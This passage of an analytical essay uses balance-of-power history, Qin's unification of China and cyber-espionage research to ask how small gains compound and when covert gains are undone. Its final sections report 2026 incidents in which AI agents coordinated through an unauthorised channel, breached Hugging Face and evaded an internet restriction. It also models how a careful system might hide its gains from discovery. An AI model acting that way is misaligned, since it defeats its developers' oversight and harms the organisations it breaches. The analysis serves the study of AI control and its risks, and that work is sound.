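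The follower in the main simulations also doesn't try harder as it falls behind. Sytsma gives both economies the same savings rate and fixes the strength of each feedback at the start of a run. The paradox of power suggests that a poorer rival might devote more of its income to catching up. This could keep the hardware gap small for a while, but if the leader becomes ten times as rich and spends a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income to match it.

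A follower in that position might look for allies, but the model has only two blocs and no third party that could join either. Sytsma also leaves out institutional responses, such as new laws or international agreements, and assumes that AI does what its operators want. If the members of a coalition combined their resources, the leader's initial advantage would be smaller, but this would only delay an unstable lead. If they also shared technology, they might catch up faster, which would make λx more negative and could turn the unstable lead into one that fades.

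## Whether rival states combine against a growing power in time

In the RAND model, neither economy has neighbours that could take its side. A real rising state usually has several neighbours. How far it expands depends on what it gains from each one it defeats, and on whether the others unite while they are still strong enough to stop it.

### Conquest that pays for more conquest

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a resource cumulative when holding it helps a state protect or acquire other resources. An iron mine is cumulative if the state can turn the iron into weapons, and so is a mountain pass that leads into the next country. A province whose people hide their grain and blow up bridges may tie down more soldiers than it supplies.

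Suppose a state with a strength of 100 conquers six neighbours, each with a strength of 40, one at a time. The table shows how its strength changes if each conquest adds 20 units, adds nothing or subtracts 10.

| Conquests | Remaining neighbours combined | State, if each adds 20 | State, if each adds nothing | State, if each costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 240 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
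| 1 | 200 | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 160 | 140 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 160 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 80 | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

The more the state gains from each victory, the less time its neighbours have to unite. If it gains 20 units from each conquest, it is stronger than all its remaining neighbours together after three. If it gains nothing, this takes four conquests, and if it loses 10 units each time, it takes five. Even a conquest that brings in nothing helps, because the remaining neighbours lose a potential ally. But if the state lost 20 units in each conquest, it would have only 40 left after three and would be no stronger than any single neighbour.

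Many scholars think that conquering a modern country loses money, because its people's strong sense of nationhood leads them to strike, sabotage machinery and work slowly, and the occupier has to spend heavily on soldiers and police. Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) tested this view on five occupations of industrial societies: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945, Western Europe under the Nazis, and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union.

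Liberman concluded that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal. After the armistice of 1940, for example, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the cost of the occupation. Rich countries have more to take, and economic development also gives the occupier more ways to coerce people, because someone who lives in a city and depends on wages and rations can't easily refuse to cooperate. Liberman suggests that a cautious estimate would count a conquered country as worth half as much as a willing ally, which corresponds to the 20-unit column in the table.

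In Liberman's account, conquest did not bring significant rewards in Belgium during the First World War or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, because the occupiers were not ruthless enough. It can also fail to pay if the territory is too poor or the occupier doesn't stay long enough to benefit from developing it.

Liberman counts only the economic gains and costs of the occupation itself. He accepts that conquest usually doesn't pay once you include the costs of winning the territory and of retaliation by other states. Nazi Germany extracted a lot from Western Europe and still lost the war to a coalition.

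Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, thinks the sample is biased because it contains only countries that an invader managed to defeat and hold. A population that gives up quickly in war may also give little trouble afterwards. France was easy for the Nazis to conquer and occupy, but Britain might have been much harder to control if they had defeated it. This objection does less damage to the argument about small gains, since a patient state would also start with the neighbours least likely to resist. Its later conquests would be harder, because only the stubborn ones would be left.

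Brooks also disputes the Soviet case. The Soviet Union took substantial resources out of East Germany just after the Second World War but very little from the rest of Eastern Europe. A RAND study estimated that in 1980 the empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that cost, or just under 2 per cent of national product. In 1988 a report that put the subsidies to East European allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier.

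Liberman replies that these countries spent more on their armies than they received in subsidies, so the Soviet Union still gained overall. That holds only if the armies would have fought for the Soviets. Soviet forces had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia to keep them in the bloc, and Brooks doubts that soldiers from these countries would have been loyal in a war with the West.

Brooks also argues that conquering the most advanced countries has become less profitable since the Second World War. Companies now spread production over many countries, form alliances with foreign firms and invest abroad more easily, and rich economies depend more on knowledge. An invader that seizes a factory might therefore control only one stage of making a product, and could lose the foreign partners and skilled staff who made the factory valuable. Brooks infers this from how modern production works rather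 than from an occupation that failed for these reasons. If he is right, seizing territory is now a worse way for an actor to compound its gains than it was in 1940.

### How often rivals unite

Most of the evidence that states unite against a rising power comes from modern Europe, where scholars developed the theory. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the theory on systems outside modern Europe, in eight case studies by political scientists and historians that together span more than 2,000 years. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

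If Waltz's theory holds everywhere, threatened states should usually balance against a potential hegemon, and systems with several great powers should be much more common than systems with one. The contributors looked for both patterns, and the editors concluded that much of the conventional wisdom "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". Balances did form, but there was no general tendency towards them. Assyria, Rome, and the Chinese state of Qin each overcame the rivals around it.

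*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) gives several reasons why states failed to combine against a growing power. Threatened states left the fighting to one another, their own elites blocked reforms that would have made them stronger, and they were often unsure which of several powerful neighbours was the most dangerous. A conqueror's success also depended on whether it could govern the territory it took. Sometimes a system regained its balance only because new states joined it from outside.

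These cases can show that balancing isn't a universal law. They are a weaker guide to how often it fails, because there are only eight systems, and they differ in almost every way, including how well their records survive. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon thought that a weak version of the theory might be worth saving. He explained in a Duck of Minerva post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that this version would separate the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about results. States might always feel pressure to resist the strongest power, and one state might still end up ruling the rest.

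In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, a study of alliances over the past five centuries, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that European states often allied against the leading land power in Europe, but that states allied much less often against the leading power in worldwide maritime trade. As the sea power grew more dominant, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it.

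Levy and Thompson explain the difference by arguing that a great land power may want its neighbours' territory, whereas a sea power mostly wants access to markets. They are therefore not puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

States may also have allied with the leading sea power because they feared a land power, as Napoleon's enemies did when they took British money and support. If so, the sea power's popularity depended partly on another state being more frightening, and might not last without that threat.

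Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that European states systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leading land powers. A leading state could therefore build up its strength through small gains for some time before it met organised resistance. That resistance came soon enough to prevent hegemony in Europe, but too late in ancient China.

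### The rise of Qin

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares Europe between 1495 and 1815 with China between 656 and 221 BC. The Chinese states sent envoys, marked borders and formed alliances much as European states did. For more than three centuries they stopped each state that tried to dominate. An alliance led by the state of Qi halted the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and later would-be conquerors overreached or met similar opposition.

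Qin began as one of the weaker great powers, on the western edge of the state system. Between 419 and 385 BC it lost large areas west of the Yellow River to its neighbour Wei. From 356 BC it carried out reforms modelled on its rivals' but more thorough. It replaced aristocrats with officials chosen on merit and extended its administration to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, which made farms more productive, and taxed almost everything above subsistence. It conscripted soldiers, rewarded victory with land and honours, and punished deserters with torture or death.

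By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving at least one great power before the reforms (7 per cent), and 51 of 95 afterwards (54 per cent). Qin took nearby land first, then used it as a base for the next campaign, which made it easier to fight far from home.

Qin's rivals called uniting against it *hezong*, and diplomats were promoting the idea by the 320s BC. But the six other leading states, Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao, were also trying to take land from one another. They fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often attacked a state that was already fighting someone else. Zhang Yi, a strategist who advised Qin's king, thought an alliance impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money".

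Qin also divided its rivals on purpose, through a strategy called *lianheng*. Hui tells how this worked in several crises:

- In 341 BC, after Qi had badly beaten Wei, Qin invaded Wei as well. Qin's commander was not sure he could win, so he invited Wei's commander to peace talks, took him prisoner and seized territory with little fighting.
- In 312 BC, Qi and Chu were allies, and each was stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of land if it abandoned Qi. (One *li* is about half a kilometre, and historians disagree about whether the offer meant an area or a length.) Chu accepted and received only 6. Its furious king attacked Qin twice and lost 600 *li* and two cities, while Qi, Chu's former ally, looked on.
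- In 284 BC, an alliance crushed Qi, which for decades had seemed at least as dangerous as Qin. Qin had helped to turn the other states' fears against its rival.
- In 279 BC, Qin made peace with Zhao so that it could safely attack Chu, and took the western half of Chu's territory.
- In 262 BC, Qin attacked Zhao itself. Two years later it still had not won, so it bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the army's capable commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat.

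By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it. They still nearly recovered in 247 BC, when an alliance under a single general, from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up.

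From 236 BC Qin moved faster. Its strategist Li Si warned that if it delayed, the other states might recover and unite again. Qin conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221 BC.

Over the whole period, Qin fought 51 wars of expansion and won 47 of them. Alliances responded only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances. The other three beat it, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

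According to Hui, most of the six states were already too weak to hold together by the time they understood the danger. Qin became the unmistakable threat only in 284 BC, after Han and Wei had lost their best troops and Qi had collapsed. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers, which made recovery harder. Han and Wei began to hand over land without a fight.

Han Fei, a philosopher who lived through the last decades of the struggle, wrote that a state that sided with Qin had to keep giving up land until nothing was left, while one that joined the alliance wore out its armies rescuing neighbours that were about to fall. By that stage, either choice could be reasonable for a single state and disastrous for all six.

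Hui's counts are firmer evidence than the tales of trickery, which later compilers may have embellished. She treats diplomacy as only one cause of Qin's rise and considers the reforms the most important, because a state that could tax, recruit and govern well could turn each conquest into new prefectures and counties that supplied the next campaign. In Van Evera's terms, the reforms made land cumulative. But a well-organised Qin was still weaker than Qi and Chu together in 312 BC, when it persuaded them to break their alliance.

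Qin's control did not last. The First Emperor demanded so much labour, tax and military service that rebellions broke out across the country after his death, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. The centralised state he had built survived, and the Han dynasty used it to rule a united empire.

### Why Napoleon met stronger opposition

Hui also asks why no European state conquered all its rivals, as Qin did. Part of her answer is that the strongest ones were badly run. France and the Habsburgs hired expensive mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices to raise cash, and both were constantly close to bankruptcy. They could beat weaker neighbours but could seldom hold or profit from what they took.

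If Europe's would-be conquerors were too disorganised to benefit from their gains, the coalitions deserve less credit for stopping them. A better-run state might have got further against the same opposition.

Revolutionary France came closest to doing in Europe what Qin had done in China. It abolished the sale of offices, taxed its people directly and conscripted soldiers, and under Napoleon its conquests began to pay. Napoleon also used Qin's diplomatic strategy, perhaps without knowing it, by lining up most of Europe against one isolated enemy at a time. Hui thinks that in 1810 he was on the verge of bringing Europe under a single ruler.

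Napoleon faced several disadvantages that Qin did not. Qin's reforms were more thorough versions of what its rivals already did, so for many decades it did not seem especially alarming, whereas France's reforms were revolutionary and everyone could see the threat. In the middle of the fourth century BC, Qin also claimed that it only wanted to regain its place among the great powers, which was believable after its recent defeats. Finally, Qin could absorb neighbours that already had working administrations, while Napoleon found European states harder to govern.

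Britain remained determined to check France. Some scholars still think opposition to Napoleon was weak, since many states made deals with him. Hui claims only that it was much stronger than the opposition to Qin.

### Siding with the stronger state

Some of Qin's neighbours gave in or looked for a share of the spoils instead of resisting it. Scholars have long disputed how often states do this. Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia and found that states usually balance against the most threatening power and rarely join it.

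Schweller thinks this result depends on what Walt counted. Walt treats bandwagoning as giving in to a threat, so he looks at how threatened states respond. That leaves out opportunists such as Italy, which entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was already collapsing. Schweller argues that states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains. If so, Walt could be right that threatened states usually resist, and a rising power could still attract many followers.

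A rising power can gain more by bribing a rival to join it than by conquering one. Suppose a state with a strength of 100 faces six others with 20 each, or 120 in all. If it conquers one and gets half its strength, it leads by 110 to 100. If one joins it willingly, it leads by 120 to 100. If one stays neutral, the two sides are level at 100.

Deborah Larson argues that an insecure ruler can benefit from siding with a strong power, because the power stops supporting the ruler's domestic opponents and offers economic help. Walt replies that such states are weak in any case, and that his theory already predicts weak states will side with the stronger power more often.

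Democratic politics may also slow the response. Robert Kaufman blames its constraints for the late reaction to Hitler in the 1930s. Walt answers that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939. On either explanation, if rivals need clear evidence of hostile aims before they act, a power that keeps its aims ambiguous has more time to accumulate small gains.

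Schweller later used "underbalancing" for cases in which threatened states respond too weakly or not at all. He looked for the cause inside those states, where leaders may disagree about whether a threat exists or what to do about it, and a divided society may not accept the taxes and military service that resistance requires. Zhao's court, whose officials took Qin's money, would be an extreme example.

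Acheson's fear that losing Greece would lead to further losses had old precedents. In 1635 the Count-Duke of Olivares, who governed Spain for its king, feared that if Milan, Flanders or Germany were lost, the rest of the monarchy's territories would follow one after another. Napoleon thought his power would fail without new victories. The political scientist Jack Snyder, who edited a book on these domino beliefs with Jervis, observed that defenders of distant commitments usually feared that one loss would lead to others, and that most challengers hoped it would.

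Snyder nevertheless regards balancing and the rising cost of expansion as "two of the most powerful regularities in international politics". A belief in dominoes can also be convenient, since it justifies almost any war at the edge of an empire. But after France's victories in 1794, its minister Lazare Carnot warned that annexing too much would weaken the country and lead to endless war.

### Simulated systems of states

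There are few historical systems of states to compare, so some researchers have simulated artificial ones. In 1977 Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka simulated a world of 98 hexagonal states that could attack weaker neighbours and form alliances. The simulation did not reliably settle into a balance of power, and could end with one state ruling everything. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll later extended this approach to compare states that followed different rules about when to fight and whom to help.

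Lars-Erik Cederman found in simulations published in the 1990s that a single dominant state could be more likely when defence was easier than attack, though one might expect the opposite.

Making conquest harder protects every state at first but can leave them all exposed later. Suppose a state needs three times its neighbour's strength to conquer it. Very few states ever have that much, so most stay small. The first state to reach that ratio meets only small neighbours, none large enough to stop it. If a state needs only one and a half times its neighbour's strength, many start conquering at once, and several large states survive that can hold one another back.

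The simulations are more useful for checking reasoning than as evidence about real states. They usually assume that a winner can use what it has captured, but Liberman and Brooks disagree about whether real conquerors can. The simulated states also lack some of the methods Qin used to win, such as bribing an enemy's ministers.

### Firms, factions and AI systems

A large company is in some ways like a leading sea power. Its customers and suppliers gain from dealing with it, so they have less reason to unite against it than they would against an invader. But unlike a state, a company has governments above it that can tax it, regulate it or break it up, so the failures of alliances between states are weak evidence of how well a competition authority works.

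A small faction that tries to take over a government faces opponents who live under the same laws and may work in the same building. Qin's methods would still be useful to the faction, which could promise each rival something at another's expense or have a capable opponent removed.

Qin had its own land and army, and it lost to three alliances without ever being in danger of disappearing. A misaligned AI system on its developers' computers could lose everything the first time they caught it. But competing companies might behave like the six Chinese states. Each could keep using a system it half distrusted because its rivals were doing the same, and hope that somebody else would pay for the precautions.

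Speed also affects whether rivals combine in time. Qin's rise took 135 years from the first reforms to the conquest of Qi, which gave its neighbours time for eight attempts at an alliance. A system that gained influence over months would leave time for fewer attempts. It would also have fewer chances to recover from being discovered, so it would have a stronger reason than Qin did to hide its gains.

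## Whether gains made covertly are kept or undone

Rivals can't unite against a gain they haven't noticed, but a victim that later discovers the gain may take it back. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from government spying and hacking.

### Cyber persistence theory

Cyber persistence theory, developed by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, holds that states can gain power through a continuous series of small computer intrusions, without going to war. US Cyber Command soon adopted the theory's main recommendation, to contest adversaries' operations all the time instead of waiting for a serious attack.

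*Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2020) models its theory on Waltz's. Waltz started from the absence of any authority above states, while this theory starts from the computer networks that connect almost everyone and keep rival states in constant contact, even in peacetime. The networks are full of weaknesses but resilient, so a state can exploit those weaknesses on a large scale without bringing down a system it relies on itself. Breaking in often takes few resources, and there is a lot worth taking. A state that waits for others to act will therefore lose ground. To stay secure, it has to keep exploiting its rivals' weaknesses while it repairs its own.

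States also have a reason to keep each intrusion small. If an intrusion did as much damage as an armed attack, the victim could respond with conventional weapons and claim self-defence. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the resulting pattern "agreed competition", although the agreement is at first only tacit.

They describe each intrusion as a fait accompli, like the small land grabs in the first section. The intruder takes something and keeps it if the victim would rather accept the loss than escalate. One theft changes little, but they think a campaign of many thefts could shift the balance of power. Their main example is North Korea, which came under much tougher UN sanctions in 2016. In 2019 a UN panel estimated that the country had raised about $2 billion for its weapons programmes, partly by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

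The example shows that small thefts can add up to a sum that matters without compounding. A country that steals $20 million a month has stolen $2 billion after 100 months, but it is still stealing at the same rate. Its gains would compound only if it spent some of the money on more hackers or better tools, and these brought in more than they cost.

### Judging a campaign as a whole

Someone who looks at intrusions one at a time may miss their combined effect. In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett and Smeets (2020) distinguish an operation, a set of coordinated actions against a computer or network, from a campaign, a series of coordinated operations that build towards a larger result. They would judge a campaign by whether it shifts the distribution of power in favour of the state that runs it. A state might plan such a shift and fail to achieve it, so evidence of a plan doesn't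 show that the campaign succeeded.

Western officials say China steals information on a massive scale. In 2014 Chinese hackers took the records of almost 22 million current and former employees from the US government's personnel office, including background checks and 5.6 million people's fingerprints. But there are few publicly reported cases, if any, in which the Chinese government has used hacking to disrupt or destroy computer systems abroad, so by that measure China could pass for the most peaceful of the major cyber powers.

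China could combine these with medical data stolen from the insurer Anthem, travel records from United Airlines and hotel reservations from Marriott. With all four, an intelligence service could work out who holds a sensitive job, who has debts and who has stayed in which city. In this case one gain does make the next more valuable, because a list of hotel guests is more useful to someone who already has a list of officials.

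Slow campaigns are also harder to notice. Harknett and Smeets contrast a "slow-bleed" strategy with a "quick-stab" one, and point out that when thefts from different organisations are years apart, the victim may not connect them.

Their standard is hard to apply because it requires knowing what would have happened without the thefts. Estimates of what Chinese hacking costs Western countries run from a few billion dollars a year to hundreds of billions. Investigators also can't always tell whether hackers in China work for the state, and some of the groups are probably ordinary criminals.

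### Speed, intensity and control

A covert gain may also be difficult to use. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations usually achieve too little to affect the balance of power. He compares them with older forms of subversion, in which a spy joins an organisation and damages it from inside. Both depend on secrecy. A government can arrest a spy it discovers, and a company that finds an intruder's program can delete it and repair the weakness that let it in. A secret war can continue after it is exposed, but discovery usually ends a subversive operation.

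An intruder wants to act quickly, have a large effect and stay in control of what happens, but Maschmeyer argues that improving one of these usually makes the others worse. An intruder in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. One that reaches many computers is more likely to be noticed and may do damage it didn't intend. An intruder that tries to avoid these problems has to work slowly or settle for a small effect. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took about five years to develop. An antivirus firm in Belarus found it in 2010 because it had spread far beyond its target, apparently by accident.

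Maschmeyer tested the argument on five disruptive operations in Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. He expected the trade-off to matter less there than almost anywhere else, because the languages are similar, much of Ukraine's industrial equipment was Russian, and the main group, Sandworm, had years to improve.

| Operation | Preparation | Immediate effect | How long it lasted |
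| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers | Up to 20 hours, ending before the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut power to part of the city | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a very large scale | Permanent for the lost data |
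| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Disrupted a small number of targets | Little lasting effect |

Only NotPetya had strategic value that Maschmeyer could measure, because its damage was large enough to show up in Ukraine's national income. It also spread to companies abroad, including the shipping firm Maersk, and he attributes the scale of the attack to the hackers losing control of it. In the most ambitious operation, against the Kyiv grid, an error kept the program from doing the lasting damage it was capable of.

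The 2015 operation is an exception to the rule that discovery means failure. All the affected power companies had found the intrusion months before the blackout, but none reported it or acted on it. Maschmeyer puts this down to luck. But an actor that makes small gains may be able to count on some inaction of this kind, since a victim that sees only a minor intrusion has less reason to respond.

The test is fairly easy for the theory to pass, because a slow, small or badly controlled operation would fit it, and only an operation that did well in every respect would count against it. Four of the five operations also came from the same group. The stronger finding is that four of the five achieved almost nothing of strategic value, even though conditions favoured the attacker.

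Russia's lasting gains in Ukraine in those years came by means other than hacking. It took Crimea in 2014 with unmarked soldiers and local allies, and Maschmeyer finds no sign that hacking contributed. A study of the fighting, summarised in War on the Rocks' *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, found no significant correlation between cyber operations and military ones. According to a review in Lawfare, Maschmeyer has since argued that hacking is often less effective than older methods of subversion and sometimes more likely to cause escalation.

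All of Maschmeyer's cases are attempts to disrupt or damage something, and he leaves out operations that only collect information. An intruder that wants to turn off the power has to stay hidden until it is ready to act, but one that wants data can take it on the first day, and deleting its program afterwards doesn't undo the theft. His evidence is therefore weaker against cyber persistence theory, whose main examples are thefts.

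Fischerkeller and Harknett had already answered a similar argument from the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay. Gartzke and Lindsay think that hacking relies on deception, and that an intruder can't deceive many well-defended targets at once because each one takes a separate effort. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that hacking is a poor way to threaten or coerce anyone. But they point out that many badly defended organisations hold things worth having now, such as the hundreds or thousands of companies from which Chinese hackers have tried to take American trade secrets. A state that targets them can run many operations at once.

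### Whether constant contact leads to a balance

Even if no single theft is decisive, rivals might undo one another's gains often enough to keep a balance. This idea is part of the reasoning behind persistent engagement, the strategy that grew out of the theory. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition*, defend the strategy as a way to thwart adversaries' campaigns by continuously anticipating and exploiting vulnerabilities. They also expect that as rivals respond to each other, they will learn what the other side tolerates and become more predictable.

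Healey and Snyder think this could work only if the rivals wanted compatible things. In what they call balanced competition, each side tries to get as much as it can within fixed limits, and neither expects to win outright. In a competition for dominance, each side holds back for now but hopes to win eventually. Each would then lose a great deal by submitting to the other, so each has reason to take greater risks before giving in.

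They place cyber persistence theory closer to the first model, and the countries involved closer to the second. They think Russia's leaders feel secure only if they can destabilise the West, and that China's leaders believe they need to steal technology and be able to threaten American infrastructure. A senior Pentagon official has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain".

Rivals may also disagree about who started a dispute. According to American intelligence agencies, President Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he blamed the United States for two embarrassments, the Panama Papers leak of offshore financial records and the Olympic doping scandal. He may have seen the interference as a response, but most Americans saw it as an unprovoked attack, and relations got worse.

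Defence would also have to be cheaper than attack. If a dollar of defence cancelled more than a dollar of attack, each side could protect itself without threatening the other, and the rivalry might become more stable. Healey and Snyder see nothing like this in cyberspace at present. They also warn that apparent stability may exist only because the great powers have avoided direct war with each other for eighty years.

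One of the steepest falls in hostile activity that Harknett and Smeets know of followed political pressure, not counter-attacks. In 2013 the Obama administration began publicly pressing China over the theft of trade secrets. Two years later the two presidents agreed that neither government would support such theft, and Chinese operations of this kind dropped sharply. The drop may not have lasted, since Harknett and Smeets cite later reports that China had stepped up its industrial espionage again.

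An unstable rivalry doesn't necessarily favour either side, since two countries that steal equally useful secrets from each other may keep the same relative strength. To find out whether covert gains can change relative strength, researchers need a case in which they can measure both what one side stole and how it used the information.

### What stolen knowledge is worth

The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson found such a case in East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), they used records of the information that East German informants sent home between 1970 and 1989. For each industry, they linked this information to the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital).

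The productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries where East Germany received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. This is unusually direct evidence that many small covert gains can accumulate and last for years. The gains didn't close the gap, however, and East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

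Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. The effect was stronger in industries that were already close to West German standards, perhaps because their engineers could make better use of what they received. If so, a follower that has caught up a little could gain more from its next theft.

A thief can take only what somebody else has already discovered, so theft, like other forms of diffusion, yields less as the follower closes the gap with the leader. At best, espionage alone lets the follower catch up. To get ahead, the follower would have to make its own discoveries or slow the leader down.

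Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are now too complex for a country to copy easily, even with the plans. They examined China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters. As Harknett and Smeets summarize the findings, China obtained a massive amount of data on the F-35 but gained relatively little from it, though one gain was a fighter that is harder to detect by radar from the front.

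Harknett and Smeets accept this result but doubt that it settles the matter. Much of what China steals is simpler than a stealth fighter. Stolen plans can also show a rival how to defeat a weapon without building one like it. They also quote the analyst Robert Farley, who observed that China was some 20 years behind the United States in stealth technology but ahead of every other country. Farley credits legitimate purchases and heavy state investment as well as theft, so it is hard to say how much of China's position came from spying.

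The F-35 also shows how a victim can partly undo a theft without recovering anything. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, rewrote some of the aircraft's software and redesigned communications equipment and antennas, which made the stolen plans less useful. Harknett and Smeets count this as a further loss to the United States, because the work diverted time and money.

### The chance of losing everything

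Discovery undoes some covert gains more than others. A victim can't make a thief forget a stolen design or return money already spent, and stolen fingerprint records stay useful because people can't change their fingerprints. But a victim can change its passwords, delete an intruder's program and shut down a computer, so an actor whose power consists mainly of access to other people's systems can lose most of it in a day.

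Suppose an intruder starts with 1 unit and its holdings grow by 5 per cent at each step. At each step there is also a 2 per cent chance that the victim discovers the intruder and takes everything. The intruder's prospects are as follows.

| Steps | Chance of still holding anything | Holdings if never discovered | Average over all outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 35 | 49% | 5.5 | 2.7 |
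| 100 | 13% | 131.5 | 17 |

After 100 steps the intruder has gained 17-fold on average, but it has probably lost everything. If 100 separate intruders tried this, about 87 would be discovered and end with nothing. The average is high only because the other 13 would each have more than 130 times what they started with.

If the intruder cares only about its average outcome, one more step is worth taking as long as the risk of discovery is below about 4.8 per cent, since 1.05 × 0.952 is roughly 1. If it mainly wants to avoid losing what it has, it should stop much sooner.

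The result also changes a great deal if the intruder loses less when discovered. Suppose the victim finds the intruder just as often but can recover only half of what was taken, and the intruder then carries on. Over 100 steps, the most likely number of discoveries is two, which leaves the intruder with about 30 units. The intruder can be caught repeatedly and still come out far ahead. This is more like a state whose spies get expelled than a person who goes to prison.

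An intruder could also divide its holdings into separate parts. If it had ten, and finding one did not help the victim find the others, the chance that at least one survived 100 steps would rise from 13 to 76 per cent. But one discovery often leads to others. Harknett and Smeets mention researchers who linked the hacking of American government computers in the 1990s to a group still active about twenty years later, partly by examining an old server that a British company had kept in storage. The security firm FireEye also concluded that several Chinese groups got their tools from one supplier. If one discovery exposes all ten parts, the chance of survival stays at 13 per cent.

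So far the risk of discovery has stayed the same as the intruder grew, but it should rise if Maschmeyer is right that wider access makes discovery more likely. Suppose that each computer the intruder controls carries a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery each month. The total monthly chance is then 1 per cent with 10 computers, about 10 per cent with 100, and 63 per cent with 1,000. If the intruder's holdings grow by 5 per cent a month and one discovery loses them all, the risk outweighs the growth beyond about 50 computers. The intruder's gains would level off there even if no rival organised against it. To get further, it would have to become harder to notice on each computer, or turn its access into something the victim can't take back.

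### AI agents discovered in 2026

In 2026 several AI systems gained unauthorised access to computers. In the largest known case, between 11 and 13 July, agents taking part in a test of hacking ability at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

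METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Knowing this might have helped them do well on the test, but they couldn't have reinvested it like money or computing power. The attack is therefore evidence of large-scale unauthorised cooperation, but much weaker evidence that AI systems try to accumulate resources.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its technical report on the incident. It later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

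On 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Harmful code from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic halted its external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

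These outcomes fit Maschmeyer's trade-off fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face was fast and involved hundreds of agents, and people noticed it within days. The outcomes also show that a developer that catches some copies of a system misbehaving can restrict all of them, including those that did nothing wrong. Spreading across many copies therefore protects a system less than the example of ten independent parts suggests.

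But the restrictions after the July attack were mostly temporary. OpenAI resumed its largest training run about six weeks later, and in early September it began to release a more capable model. A company that earns money from its AI systems has a strong reason to restore their access once it thinks it has fixed the problem. Being caught therefore meant that the systems lost only part of what they had, and mostly for a limited time.

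These cases provide little evidence about systems that deliberately avoid notice over a long period. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn about a test, and they left tens of thousands of messages behind. A system with longer-term aims might act rarely, alone, and only where it expected nobody to look.

A count of known incidents cannot show how common rule-breaking AI systems are. Suppose five such systems are reckless and five are careful, and people discover a reckless one 90 per cent of the time and a careful one 10 per cent of the time. They would find about five, nearly all reckless, and might conclude that rule-breaking systems are easy to catch, although the ones they missed would nearly all be careful.

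There is some evidence that disclosure can be delayed even when systems have no known plan to hide. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, and the company disclosed them at the end of July. Until then, nobody outside the company could have responded, except perhaps the organisations involved.

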